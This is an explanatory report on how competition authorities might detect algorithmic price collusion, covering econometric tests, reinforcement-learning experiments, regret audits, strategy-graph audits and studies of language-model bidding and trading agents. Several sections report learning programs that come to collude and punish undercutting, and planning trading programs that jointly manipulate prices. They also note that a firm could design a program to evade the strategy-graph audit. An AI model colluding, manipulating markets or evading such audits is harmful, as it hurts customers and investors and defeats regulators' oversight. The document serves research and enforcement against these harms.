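The instrument can also reflect changes in a brand's pricing policy. Suppose a brand's headquarters began setting all its stations' prices centrally in 2017, without any new software, and told them to avoid price wars. The stations would change their prices more often and react faster, so they would look like adopters, and the brand's measured share of adopters would rise. The policy would also raise margins. Assad and colleagues' alternative instrument, the availability of fast internet in the area, does not depend on brands in this way, and it gave similar but somewhat larger estimates. However,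 neighbouring stations usually have access to the same internet service, so this instrument is less useful for separating one station's adoption from its rival's.

It also matters whether neighbouring stations bought from the same vendor, which the price records don't show. Two separate programs may have learned to avoid undercutting each other. One vendor may have used both stations' data to set both prices. Or the same program, used at both stations, may have underestimated how many customers each would lose by raising its price alone, the mistake described earlier for rent-setting software. That would be a common reaction, but like the other two explanations it would raise margins only where both stations adopted. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software stations use. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) reports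 that agencies in Brazil and Canada are already investigating petrol markets.

### Harrington's test for an agreement to adopt

When competitors use the same vendor's pricing software, a court may want to know whether they agreed to adopt it or each decided alone. Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, argues that the vendor would design the software differently in the two cases. In his model, the vendor can see the state of demand, but its clients can't. The vendor chooses a pricing rule and a fee, and the most it can charge a firm is how much more the firm earns with the software than it would by refusing it.

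If the firms have agreed that either all of them or none will adopt the software, one firm's refusal means that no firm uses it. The vendor can then charge the most by maximising its clients' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. But if each firm decides alone, a firm that refuses still competes with rivals that use the software, and it benefits if the software raises their prices.

Suppose the invented market has many competing stations, nearly all of which use the software, and r is now the average price of a station's rivals. If the software recommends a price of 5 instead of the competitive price of 4, each station using it earns 20 a day instead of 18. A station that doesn't use it can charge 4.25 and earn 21.13. No station deciding for itself would pay to earn less, so the vendor gains nothing by adding a markup to the recommended price and can charge only for its knowledge of demand.

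Putting the invented market's numbers into Harrington's formulas gives these average prices:

| Share of stations using the software | Users, if they adopted by agreement | Non-users, in the same case | All stations, if each adopted independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.22 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.00 |
| 75% | 4.92 | 4.18 | 4.00 |
| 100% | 5.50 | n/a | 4.00 |

The test is whether the average price charged by adopting firms rises with the share of firms using the software. An investigator needs to know which firms adopted it and when, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. The share of firms using it must also vary over time or between markets. Harrington says the test can't be used in markets with two firms, because an agreement there always includes both. With three firms, the share can rise from two-thirds to 100%.

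The data also have to include weak and strong demand in their usual proportions. If the demand level is equally likely to be 7 or 13 and stations adopt independently, the vendor makes prices more sensitive to demand as more stations join. When the share of users rises from half to all, their price rises from 5 to 5.50 on strong days and falls from 3 to 2.50 on weak days. Someone with records only from strong days would wrongly conclude that there had been an agreement.

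An investigator with access to the software could test for this difference by running the software at a range of demand levels and adoption rates. Higher adoption should raise the recommended price only when demand is above average if there is no agreement, but at nearly every demand level if there is one. In the example, users' weak-day price would rise from 3.51 to 4.

Differences between firms can bias the result in either direction. If stations with high costs adopt first, users' average cost falls as others join, which could hide an agreement's effect on prices. If stations with low costs adopt first, users' prices will rise with adoption even without an agreement. A better source of variation would be delays unrelated to costs or demand, such as those that occur when a vendor has too few staff to install the software everywhere at once.

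### What a positive result would mean

Harrington describes the German study as a proof of concept for his test. But the study fits his model only loosely, because the model assumes a single vendor and Assad and colleagues don't know who the vendors were. In three-station markets, an agreement between two stations should have raised their prices somewhat, but margins rose only when all three had adopted the software. Tacit collusion that breaks down if any station stays out might explain this better than an agreement to buy software. Calder-Wang and Kim found that rents were higher where more neighbouring buildings used the same program, which is closer to the case Harrington models.

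Even a clear positive result would not prove that firms had agreed, because a program that measures demand by moving all its clients' prices together would also produce one. The more stations the program serves, the fewer customers each seems to lose from a price rise, and the higher the price it recommends. In the invented market, this mistake produces exactly the prices in the table's two columns for adoption by agreement, so price records could not distinguish the two explanations.

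Vendors might also deliberately raise their clients' prices without telling them, as Harrington suggests in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*. The clients' prices would then depend on a joint plan that the clients had not agreed to.

The prediction for independent adoption also depends on the model. In an earlier draft, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (2020), Harrington found that a vendor's software made a market less competitive even with one adopter, and more so with several. In the 2024 model, he no longer assumes that an adopter commits to its pricing rule before its rivals choose their prices. He says the two models give the same result for independent adoption as long as demand varies enough. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) also finds no markup when firms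 can override the vendor's recommendations and the vendor can cut off firms that do. Harrington discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel-pricing software hired him after he began work on the test.

### Outages, changes of vendor and one firm's costs

Firms choose whether to adopt software, so a researcher has to ask why they did. An event that firms did not choose avoids much of this problem. Suppose two stations charge 5.50 and one station's software fails, leaving its price stuck for several days. If the other station had kept its price at 5.50 only because it feared retaliation, it could now undercut safely. It would have no reason to change its price if the stations were competing and 5.50 reflected high costs.

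A price cut during the outage would therefore be evidence of tacit collusion, if demand and costs had not changed. The absence of a cut would mean little, because the working program might not detect that its rival could no longer respond. If the outage stopped both programs, both prices might freeze. The investigator would also need the vendor's records to know when the outage began, and would have to check that a surge in demand had not caused it.

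A forced change of vendor lasts longer and can separate more explanations. Suppose one of the two stations has to switch because its vendor closes. If their prices had moved together because of an error in the shared program, the link between the prices should weaken at once and stay weak. If the owners had an agreement, they could keep to it with different software. If the two programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other, margins might fall and then recover as the new program learned, perhaps after about a year.

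Secretariat's *Algorithmic Pricing, Antitrust Risk, and the Role of Economic Analysis* discusses RealPage's November 2025 settlement with the US Justice Department. The settlement could also allow a before-and-after comparison if it changed how the software sets rents. Several US cities have also restricted such software. Researchers could compare affected buildings with similar ones elsewhere, but landlords may change their behaviour simply because they know the authorities are watching.

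An event that affects every seller at once is less useful for showing how sellers respond to each other. In March 2026, after the Iran war pushed up petrol prices, Germany's economics ministry proposed allowing stations to raise their prices only once a day (Siemroth, 2026). DICE, a competition economics institute in Düsseldorf, later found that the reform's effect on margins varied with market structure, and that larger companies raised their margins less. But every station was subject to the same rule, so similar price changes could be separate reactions to it.

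A change in only one firm's costs comes closer to the ideal experiment. For example, a broken pipeline or an expired supply contract might make petrol more expensive for one of two competing stations to buy. If the other station changes its price even though its own costs and demand have stayed the same, it must be responding to its rival, directly or through a shared program.

That shows interaction, but competitors interact too. In the earlier example, when one station's cost rose from 1 to 2.50, its competitor raised its price from 4 to 4.20 although its own cost hadn't changed. If the two had been maximising joint profit, the station with the higher cost would have raised its price from 5.50 to 6.25 and the other would have stayed at 5.50. A station that ignored its rival would also have kept its price unchanged, so the absence of a response doesn't establish whether the stations are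 coordinating.

The size and length of a response can help distinguish punishment from competition if the investigator has a good estimate of demand. In the invented market, a competing station responds to a rival's price cut with a cut a quarter as large. If it cut its price by much more, or kept it low after the rival's price had recovered, it might be punishing the rival. But neighbouring stations sell nearly identical petrol, so a competing station may have to match almost all of a cut immediately to keep its customers. The quick matching in Germany could therefore be ordinary competition, although that would not readily explain why margins also rose.

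## Algorithm logs and code: testing how a strategy responds

A price record shows only how a seller behaved in situations that arose. If two petrol stations have charged 5.50 every day for a year, the record can't show what either would do if the other dropped to 4.38. But if a program sets one station's prices, an investigator who can run a copy of it can enter 4.38 as the rival's price and see how the program responds, without waiting for an outage or a broken pipeline to disrupt prices.

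The investigator may not need the source code. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) describes an authority that can only query a frozen copy of each firm's program. Querying the copy reveals more than past prices do, and firms may object to it less than to handing over their code and training data. The authority would still have to check that the copy matches the program the firm uses in the market.

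### Forcing one program to undercut

The standard test comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They built pricing programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates how much profit each possible price would bring, now and later, given the prices both firms charged last time. After each period it updates one entry:

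new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the new situation)

The learning rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience, and the discount factor, δ, is the weight on future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by charging a random one. In these experiments it explored less and less over time.

In the main version, two firms each chose among 15 prices, so there were 225 possible pairs of prices to react to. Each unit cost 1 to supply. With the demand Calvano and colleagues assumed, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and the programs typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

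The algorithms settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the level that maximizes joint profit. Eschenbaum and Meylahn later ran the same algorithm 500 times and measured the results with a collusion index, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at the maximum joint profit. The average was 0.65 and the lowest was 0.13.

Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by making one trained program undercut its rival. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. Nobody had programmed this punishment, and the programs could not exchange messages. With three or four firms, collusion was weaker, but prices still stayed well above the competitive level.

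The invented petrol market shows why this test can separate explanations that price records can't. Two stations that each charge 5.50 may be competing with a cost of 3.25, or their cost may be 1 and something else is keeping prices high. Suppose an investigator makes one station charge 4.38 for a day:

| Why both stations charge 5.50 | How the other station responds | Effect of the cut on the first station's profit |
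|---|---|---|
| They compete, and the cost is 3.25 | charges about 5.22, then returns to 5.50 | loses 2.53 on the first day |
| The cost is 1, and the programs never learned to undercut | keeps charging 5.50 | gains 2.53 |
| The cost is 1, and each program punishes undercutting | charges 4 for two days, then returns to 5.50 | gains 2.53, then loses 4.50 |

A price cut followed by a recovery isn't enough to show collusion, because the competing station in the first row does that too. The investigator also has to know roughly how large a competitive response would be.

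### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call high prices genuinely collusive if a system of reward and punishment sustains them. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) defines spurious collusion as programs reaching high prices in markets where collusion is impossible or could not be an equilibrium.

In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak found that Q-learning programs restricted output, which raised prices, and called this collusion. But the effect was larger when the programs had no memory and gave no weight to future profit. A program without memory can't punish a rival for its past actions, so Calvano and colleagues suspected that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy rather than colluded.

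Such a failure can persist if a program stops trying lower prices before it has learned what they would earn, so the way a program explores matters. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) responded to another group's work on programs that update only the entry for the price they have just charged. They found that such programs learn genuinely collusive strategies if they explore at random, and attributed the other group's different results to its use of mechanical exploration.

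Calvano and colleagues think that firms would soon drop a program that missed easy profits, and that spurious collusion should therefore matter less to competition authorities. This may be too optimistic, because a firm whose profits are above the competitive level may not notice that it could earn more, especially if its rivals' programs make the same mistake.

Another test is to give a trained program a new rival. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired programs from separate runs, the average collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. A program that had never learned to cut its price should keep it high against a new rival too, so the fall suggests that the original partners had adapted to each other. This doesn't prove that they punished undercutting, because they could have adapted in other ways. The result also suggests that high prices in a laboratory may not last when firms train their programs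 separately.

### Traders that watch the price

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, looked for the same distinction in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learning traders know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period and decide how much to buy or sell. Other traders place random orders, called noise. A market maker sees the total of all orders and sets the price. If both informed traders buy heavily on good news, they raise the price they pay, so their combined profit is higher when both trade cautiously.

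Each program observes only the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, not the other program's orders, so it can't distinguish whether an unexpectedly high price came from the other trader or from noise. After 1,000 sessions had settled, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against both traders. When the noise order was about 0.25% of a trader's usual order, the programs did not respond on average. At 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both traded more aggressively for the next two periods, with a smaller increase in the second. The increase in the first period was similar for all three sizes.

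The trading programs studied by Dou and colleagues used a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until the price crosses a threshold and then compete hard for a while. The threat of competition deters each trader from buying more than its share, but both also suffer when noise alone pushes the price across the threshold. With little noise, the collusion index averaged about 0.75 and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. When the researchers prevented the programs from seeing the previous price, the index fell to zero, which is strong evidence that collusion depended on that information.

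With very heavy noise, the programs no longer punished price movements but still earned more than they would have by competing. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a learning bias. Suppose cautious trading always earns 1, while aggressive trading gains 14 or loses 10 with equal probability, for an average of 2. A program starts with the correct estimate of 2 for aggressive trading, counts only immediate profit, and gives each new result a weight of 0.1. After one loss, the estimate falls to 0.8, so the program switches to cautious trading and gets no new results that could correct the estimate. After one gain, the estimate rises to 3.2, but the program keeps trading aggressively, so later losses can bring the estimate down.

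Both programs therefore tend to abandon aggressive trading, and each benefits because the other trades less aggressively. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and call the trigger strategy "artificial intelligence". They distinguish the two by how the programs respond to a shock and by how profits change with market conditions. The last row of the table comes from the March 2025 version of their paper.

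| | Price-trigger strategy | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| After a large price shock | both trade aggressively, then ease off | no punishment |
| When noise increases | collusive profits fall | collusive profits rise |
| When future profit counts for more | collusive profits rise | little change |
| Who mainly loses | investors who don't follow news about the asset | traders who place random orders |

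The trigger strategy fits the definition of coordination used here because it is a learned joint strategy. The learning bias is closer to a common reaction, since both programs respond to the same noise with the same flawed learning rule. All the traders in the simulations used the same algorithm and settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps produce both outcomes but isn't essential. Programs that gave less weight to their most recent results would probably be less biased, but they might still learn to punish.

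Brown (2025) objected in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion requires agreement, communication or intent. His objection is stronger for the learning bias than for the trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' terminology, whereas the trigger strategy meets Harrington's reward–punishment definition, which doesn't require an agreement.

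It is less clear how often either outcome would arise in real markets. The simulated traders needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one period a second. Dou and colleagues point out that firms often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them. But in real markets the programs would face rivals they had not trained with, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn's results for pricing programs suggest that collusion could then break down.

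### Programs that plan ahead

In a follow-up, the same researchers gave the trading programs an explicit planning module to anticipate how a trade now would change their opportunities later. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes how these programs learned to manipulate prices together. After good news, they bought enough to push the price above the asset's value. This attracted investors who buy when prices rise, and the programs then sold to them as the price came back down.

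This is harder to sustain than trading cautiously. Once the price is far above the asset's value, each trader is tempted to sell before the other. If no large bubble forms, the traders also have little opportunity to punish one who failed to cooperate. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) reports that the programs overcame these obstacles with compounded price-trigger rules. When many investors followed price trends, the programs settled on strategies that made the market more fragile.

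Trading records alone would show two funds buying after good news and selling later, which could easily be a common reaction. An investigator with access to the funds' programs could change the price path and test whether one program's selling depended on what the price revealed about the other's trades.

Goldstein considers simulation results credible because the programs cannot detect whether they are running in a laboratory or a real market. But even if a program behaves exactly as it would in real trading, the results can be misleading if the simulated investors are unrealistic. The manipulation depends on investors buying when prices rise, so an authority would need to know how many real investors do this, and how strongly.

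### Auditing a seller's regret

An authority that can't run a program may still be able to audit its logs. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed in 2024 that sellers using pricing algorithms be required to show low calibrated regret. For each price a seller charged, an auditor looks at the days on which the seller charged it and finds the price that would have earned the most on those days if rivals had kept their prices the same. Calibrated regret is the average extra profit per day that the seller could have earned by making all these replacements.

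Suppose each petrol station can charge 3, 5 or 7 and has a cost of 1. Demand is 13 − 2p + r on strong days and 7 − 2p + r on weak days, where p is the station's price and r its rival's, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Both stations charge 7 on strong days and 3 on weak ones. With the rival's price held fixed, one station's profit would be:

| Station's price | Profit on a strong day | Profit on a weak day |
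|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 36 | 0 |

The station could have earned 4 more on each strong day by replacing 7 with 5, but on weak days it could not have done better than 3. Its calibrated regret is therefore 2 a day. This is evidence against competition, because a competing station would have taken the extra profit.

A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the station's profit with what it would have earned by charging one price every day. The station averaged 22, more than the 20 it would have averaged at the best fixed price, 5, so it would pass this test even though both stations charged the joint-profit price on strong days. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the problem can arise even if neither seller knows anything about demand in advance. One seller can lead a rival's program into charging high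 prices much of the time, so that both earn more and both have low best-in-hindsight regret.

The auditor needs to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller did not charge. Under the 2024 proposal, a seller had to record each price it posted, how much it sold, and the probability that its program would choose each possible price. The program also had to have some chance of choosing every price. If a station charges 5 on one strong day in ten, an auditor can count each of those days ten times to estimate average sales at that price.

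Under this requirement, a competitive seller would fail the audit if it never used some prices, as when a shop always charges 2.99 instead of 3.00. The 2025 refinement instead has the auditor assume the highest regret consistent with the data, called pessimistic regret, for any price the seller never charges. Suppose that on strong days the station never charges 5 but sometimes charges 3 and sells 14 units. If customers never buy less at a lower price, it could have sold at most 14 units at 5, for a profit of 56. That is 20 more than it earned at 7, so the station would still fail. A shop that avoids only 3.00 should have little trouble passing, because its sales at 2.99 limit what it could have sold at 3.00.

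The refinement also lets auditors examine sellers that have not recorded probabilities. If a program changes its behaviour slowly, an auditor can estimate the probability of each price from how often the program charged it over a period. But Hartline and colleagues have not found a way to confirm from the data that a program learns slowly enough for this to work.

Uncertainty about costs also weakens the audit, because a seller passes if its regret is low at any cost the auditor considers possible. In the example, suppose the auditor accepts a cost of 2 instead of 1. On strong days, the station then appears to earn 30 whether it charges 5 or 7, so its calibrated regret is zero. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, colluding Q-learning programs failed the audit when the auditor's range of possible costs was narrow and accurate, but passed when the range extended far above the true cost.

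### What a regret audit shows about links between sellers

A seller that passes the test has responded almost as profitably as it could to the market it faced, but it may still have an agreement with a rival. The two stations that alternate discounts by the calendar would both pass, whether or not they had met to divide up the days.

The audit uses one seller's data, so it can't determine whether that seller's actions depend on another seller's. Comparing several sellers' logs would not necessarily help, because sellers can have low regret whether they respond to shared signals or exchange secret messages.

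Failing the audit doesn't prove coordination either. A badly designed program may miss profitable prices whatever its rivals do, so the audit can't separate genuine from spurious collusion. A seller may also have regret because it correctly expects a rival's program to copy its price immediately. In the earlier example, this copying made 5.50 the station's best price, but the audit holds the rival's price fixed at 5.50 and so counts the station's failure to undercut it as regret.

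Hartline and colleagues argue that competitive sellers can meet the standard, so an authority could prohibit pricing that fails it without proving an agreement. Such a pricing rule could protect customers even if no one finds out why prices were high. To establish coordination, an authority would still need to test how the programs respond to each other.

### Reading a map of the programs' moves

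A forced price cut tests one situation, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn's audit covers every possible combination of prices. For each combination, the auditor determines what each frozen program would charge next and draws an arrow to the new combination. The arrows form a strategy graph, which shows where prices would go from any starting point.

With two sellers and three prices, there are nine price combinations. If the programs always compete, all nine lead directly to both sellers charging the low price. In the clearest collusive maps, both sellers stay at a higher price once they reach it. All the other combinations lead first to both sellers charging the low price, as a punishment, and then back to the higher price.

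Eschenbaum and Meylahn count the combinations that pass through the busiest such bottleneck (maximum betweenness) and the arrows that lead directly to the final outcome (attractor in-degree). Collusive programs should have a higher maximum betweenness and a lower attractor in-degree. In the three-price market, which has 101 equilibria, at most one combination passed through the bottleneck in each competitive equilibrium, while at least five of a possible eight did in each fully collusive one.

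They then tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning programs with 15 prices. The results depended heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Average collusion index | Correlation of bottleneck size with the index | Correlation of direct arrows with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.48 | −0.35 |
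| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| All runs | 0.39 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The threat of punishment has little effect on programs that give little weight to future profit. At a discount factor of 0.1 there was hardly any collusion to detect, so the weak correlations are not surprising. But the figures for all runs partly reflect differences between programs with low and high discount factors, so they are a poor guide to how well the audit would separate firms with similar discount factors.

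These figures aren't detection rates. Even at a correlation of 0.73, bottleneck size accounts for only about 54% of the variation in the index. Eschenbaum and Meylahn don't propose a threshold for calling a pair collusive, so the audit has no known false positive rate. They recommend using it to decide which programs to examine more closely.

The measures still worked on a mix of the original pairs, trained at a discount factor of 0.95, and pairs of programs that had not trained together. Across these 1,000 pairs, the correlations were 0.69 for bottleneck size and −0.60 for direct arrows. This is more reassuring than the pooled result because the discount factor was the same for every pair.

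The audit can't detect collusion in which a single price cut leads to competition forever. In that case, the high price is in a separate part of the map and most price combinations lead to the low price, so the audit classifies the market as competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria classified as competitive were of this kind. The trained programs rarely behaved this way, but a firm that knew about the audit could design a program that did.

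A bottleneck can also have an innocent cause, such as an operational limit or an arbitrary response to prices that were rare in the program's training. Large maps are also impractical. Mapping two sellers with 15 prices and a memory of one period takes 225 queries, but mapping three sellers with a memory of two periods takes more than 11 million. The method assumes that programs have stopped learning and always respond to a situation in the same way, so it doesn't apply to many real pricing systems, including most agents built on language models.

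### Asking who would choose these settings

Even if two programs learned to collude on their own, their developers chose the settings that governed how they learned. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) ask whether each developer would have chosen those settings to maximise its own firm's profit. They model the choice as a game in which two developers each pick a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor before their programs compete.

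With ten possible values for each setting, there were 1,000 combinations per developer and a million pairs. Each pair played 40,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 40 times. Customers always bought from the cheaper seller. The developers' payoffs included profits earned while the programs were still learning, so exploration reduced those payoffs.

In the only equilibrium, both developers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of about 0.28 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices fluctuated a lot and were only slightly above the competitive level. Programs that gradually stop exploring, like those of Calvano and colleagues, were not the best choice for either developer. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that steady high prices would require the developers to coordinate their settings, which the researchers call algorithm orchestration.

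The proposed test uses only prices. An investigator checks whether the two firms' prices fluctuate, whether they follow similar distributions, and whether their average is near the bottom of the range. If any answer is no, the test rejects the hypothesis that each developer chose the best settings for its own firm. The investigator can compare the distributions with simulated ones using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 80% of one firm's prices are at or below 2, but only 50% of the simulated ones are, the gap at that price is 0.30.

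Rejecting that hypothesis is much weaker evidence of coordination than Carissimo and colleagues suggest. Two developers might separately copy the same settings from a textbook, which would be a common reaction. They might also train their programs in a simulator, where exploration loses no money, or use another kind of algorithm. Even a shop that never changes its prices would fail the test. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that their greatest limitation is not knowing which pricing algorithms firms use.

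Researchers also disagree about which settings developers would choose. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that trading firms might all keep using similar, basic algorithms, because if one firm adopted a better one, the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. But each firm would still be tempted to upgrade first, so sustaining this restraint would itself require some threat or agreement.

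Records of how developers tuned their programs could provide better evidence than the price test. Carissimo and colleagues suggest requiring firms to show that they chose settings to maximise their own profit. If the records show that a developer rejected settings that earned its own firm more to avoid lowering a rival's profit, a shared textbook would not explain the choice.

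## Controlled experiments: changing the model, the input or the link

An investigator who can run a seller's program can test how it responds to a rival, but that test doesn't explain why two programs behaved alike. They may run on the same model or have received the same data, or one may be able to observe or affect the other. These causes often occur together in a market, since a vendor may supply several firms with its model, its data and a channel to its other clients. But an experimenter can change each one separately in a laboratory.

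### Eight combinations

Suppose two agents bid on a long series of items after reading a description of each. Their bids vary for three reasons: a reaction to the description that any competent model would have (variance 2), a reaction specific to the agent's model (variance 1), and random variation (variance 1). The experimenter gives the agents either the same description or descriptions of unrelated items. In some rounds the second agent also sees the first agent's bid and shifts its own by half of the first bid's deviation from its usual level.

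| Model | Description | Correlation if neither agent sees the other's bid | Correlation if the second agent sees the first agent's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| different | same | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| same | separate | 0 | 0.45 |
| different | separate | 0 | 0.45 |

An experimenter can isolate the effect of a shared model by hiding the bids, keeping the description the same and changing only the model, which lowers the correlation from 0.75 to 0.50. Keeping the model and changing the description isolates the effect of the input. Ezaki and colleagues did this by giving agents either the same random identifier or separate ones. Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of the link. This comparison is clearest when the descriptions are separate, because then nothing else connects the bids. The private-input test described earlier relies on this.

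The experimenter needs all eight combinations because the causes interact. In this example, sharing a model makes no difference when the agents read unrelated descriptions, so an experiment that used only such descriptions would miss the effect of sharing a model. The experimenter also has to compare average bids, because correlation does not detect a constant bias. If two copies of a model always bid 10% too low, the seller loses money in every round, but the correlation does not rise.

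### Twenty models bidding on the same orders

Xu and colleagues varied the model while all the agents bid on the same simulated orders without exchanging messages. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, which made 60 agents. Each agent bid in 200 rounds at each of five temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Of the possible pairs of agents, 60 shared a model and 1,710 did not.

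Each order had six visible features: its size, volatility, urgency and complexity, the number of competing bidders, and the quoted spread between buying and selling prices. The correlation between the unexplained parts of two agents' bids depended on how many of these features the analyst controlled for. At a temperature of 0.3, the averages were:

| What the analyst controls for | Pairs on the same model | Pairs on different models |
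|---|---|---|
| size and volatility | 0.110 | 0.023 |
| all six features | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| all six, with squares and interactions, checked on rounds left out of the fit | 0.053 | 0.0001 |

About half of the first figure therefore came from agents on the same model responding in the same way to features the analyst left out. Some of the remaining 0.053 could have a similar cause. For example, if a model raises its bids sharply once an order passes a certain size, even the most detailed regression may not capture the jump.

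Under these strictest controls, developers' averages at a temperature of 0.3 ranged from −0.05 to 0.17. Only one of the five temperatures gave a clearly positive result overall:

| Temperature | Average correlation, same model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.070 | −0.025 to 0.154 |
| 0.3 | 0.053 | 0.030 to 0.078 |
| 0.6 | 0.009 | −0.025 to 0.031 |
| 1.0 | −0.008 | −0.032 to 0.014 |
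| 1.4 | −0.004 | −0.024 to 0.015 |

The correlation at a temperature of 0.3 remains significant after correcting for testing five temperatures. The estimate at 0.0 is higher, but developers' models differed so much that the interval includes zero. From 0.6 upwards, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero. Xu and colleagues also tested the trend within each developer's models and found a decline that would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries. More randomness in each bid probably obscures the part the agents have in common. Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature, though firms would then have to accept less predictable bids.

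All the agents saw the same orders, so the experiment can't show whether copies of a model would still bid alike if each saw different orders.

### Wrong answers that different models share

The near-zero correlation between different models is surprising because, on questions with a right answer, models from rival companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

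The random benchmark treats every wrong answer as equally likely. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and models that get it wrong choose them with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Two models that err independently will then agree 54% of the time, because one wrong answer is more attractive than the others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, often because that answer was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, although the best single model scored 90.5%. The shared mistakes made the vote less accurate, but the wording of the questions may explain much of the similarity.

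A few pairs were too similar for that explanation. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. An experimenter who treats models as different because different companies sell them could put a hidden copy in the wrong group. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping models from a family they had already included.

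Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro interprets as the three behaving like a single forecaster with some noise. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes, so their errors would be correlated even if their forecasts were unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen and two forecasters each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75, because both tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. On average, all three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by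 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with their own result by saying that forecasts have a true answer that all competent models approach, whereas bids do not. The measurements also differ, because Xu and colleagues removed whatever the visible features could explain before comparing bids, while the studies of wrong answers and forecasts did not remove each model's reaction to the question. A correlation of 0.77 in one study and almost zero in another therefore doesn't show that models reason similarly when forecasting and differently when bidding.

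### Seven models trading one share

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for share trading. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its fundamental value, its recent price trend, its volatility and analysts' views. The models had to decide what to trade rather than estimate the share's value.

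For each model, they removed the part of the trade explained by the price gap and compared what was left. They estimate that averaging the decisions of any number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's unexplained variance, which implies an average correlation of nearly 0.5. The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Sharing a developer made no significant difference.

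These residuals still contain every model's reaction to the price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. If two models buy because analysts are optimistic, this method counts the purchases as correlated behaviour that the price gap can't explain. More capable models may just respond to these signals more consistently. In the bidding experiment, controlling for all the visible features eliminated the correlation between different models, and the same might happen here.

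Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario, which raises the correlation by reducing random variation. If the common reaction and the randomness in one answer have equal variance, single answers correlate at 0.50 and averages of five at 0.83. The evidence on capability is also weaker than it looks, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models.

A separate simulation varied the comments that traders read. All the language-model traders in a market ran on the same model and read the same eight comments each round. When the comments were mixed, every order these traders placed moved the price towards the share's true value. When all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate of that value was 25–30% too high and told traders to use a lower one, the share of orders that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for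 Claude Sonnet 4.6. In markets made up entirely of such traders, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders.

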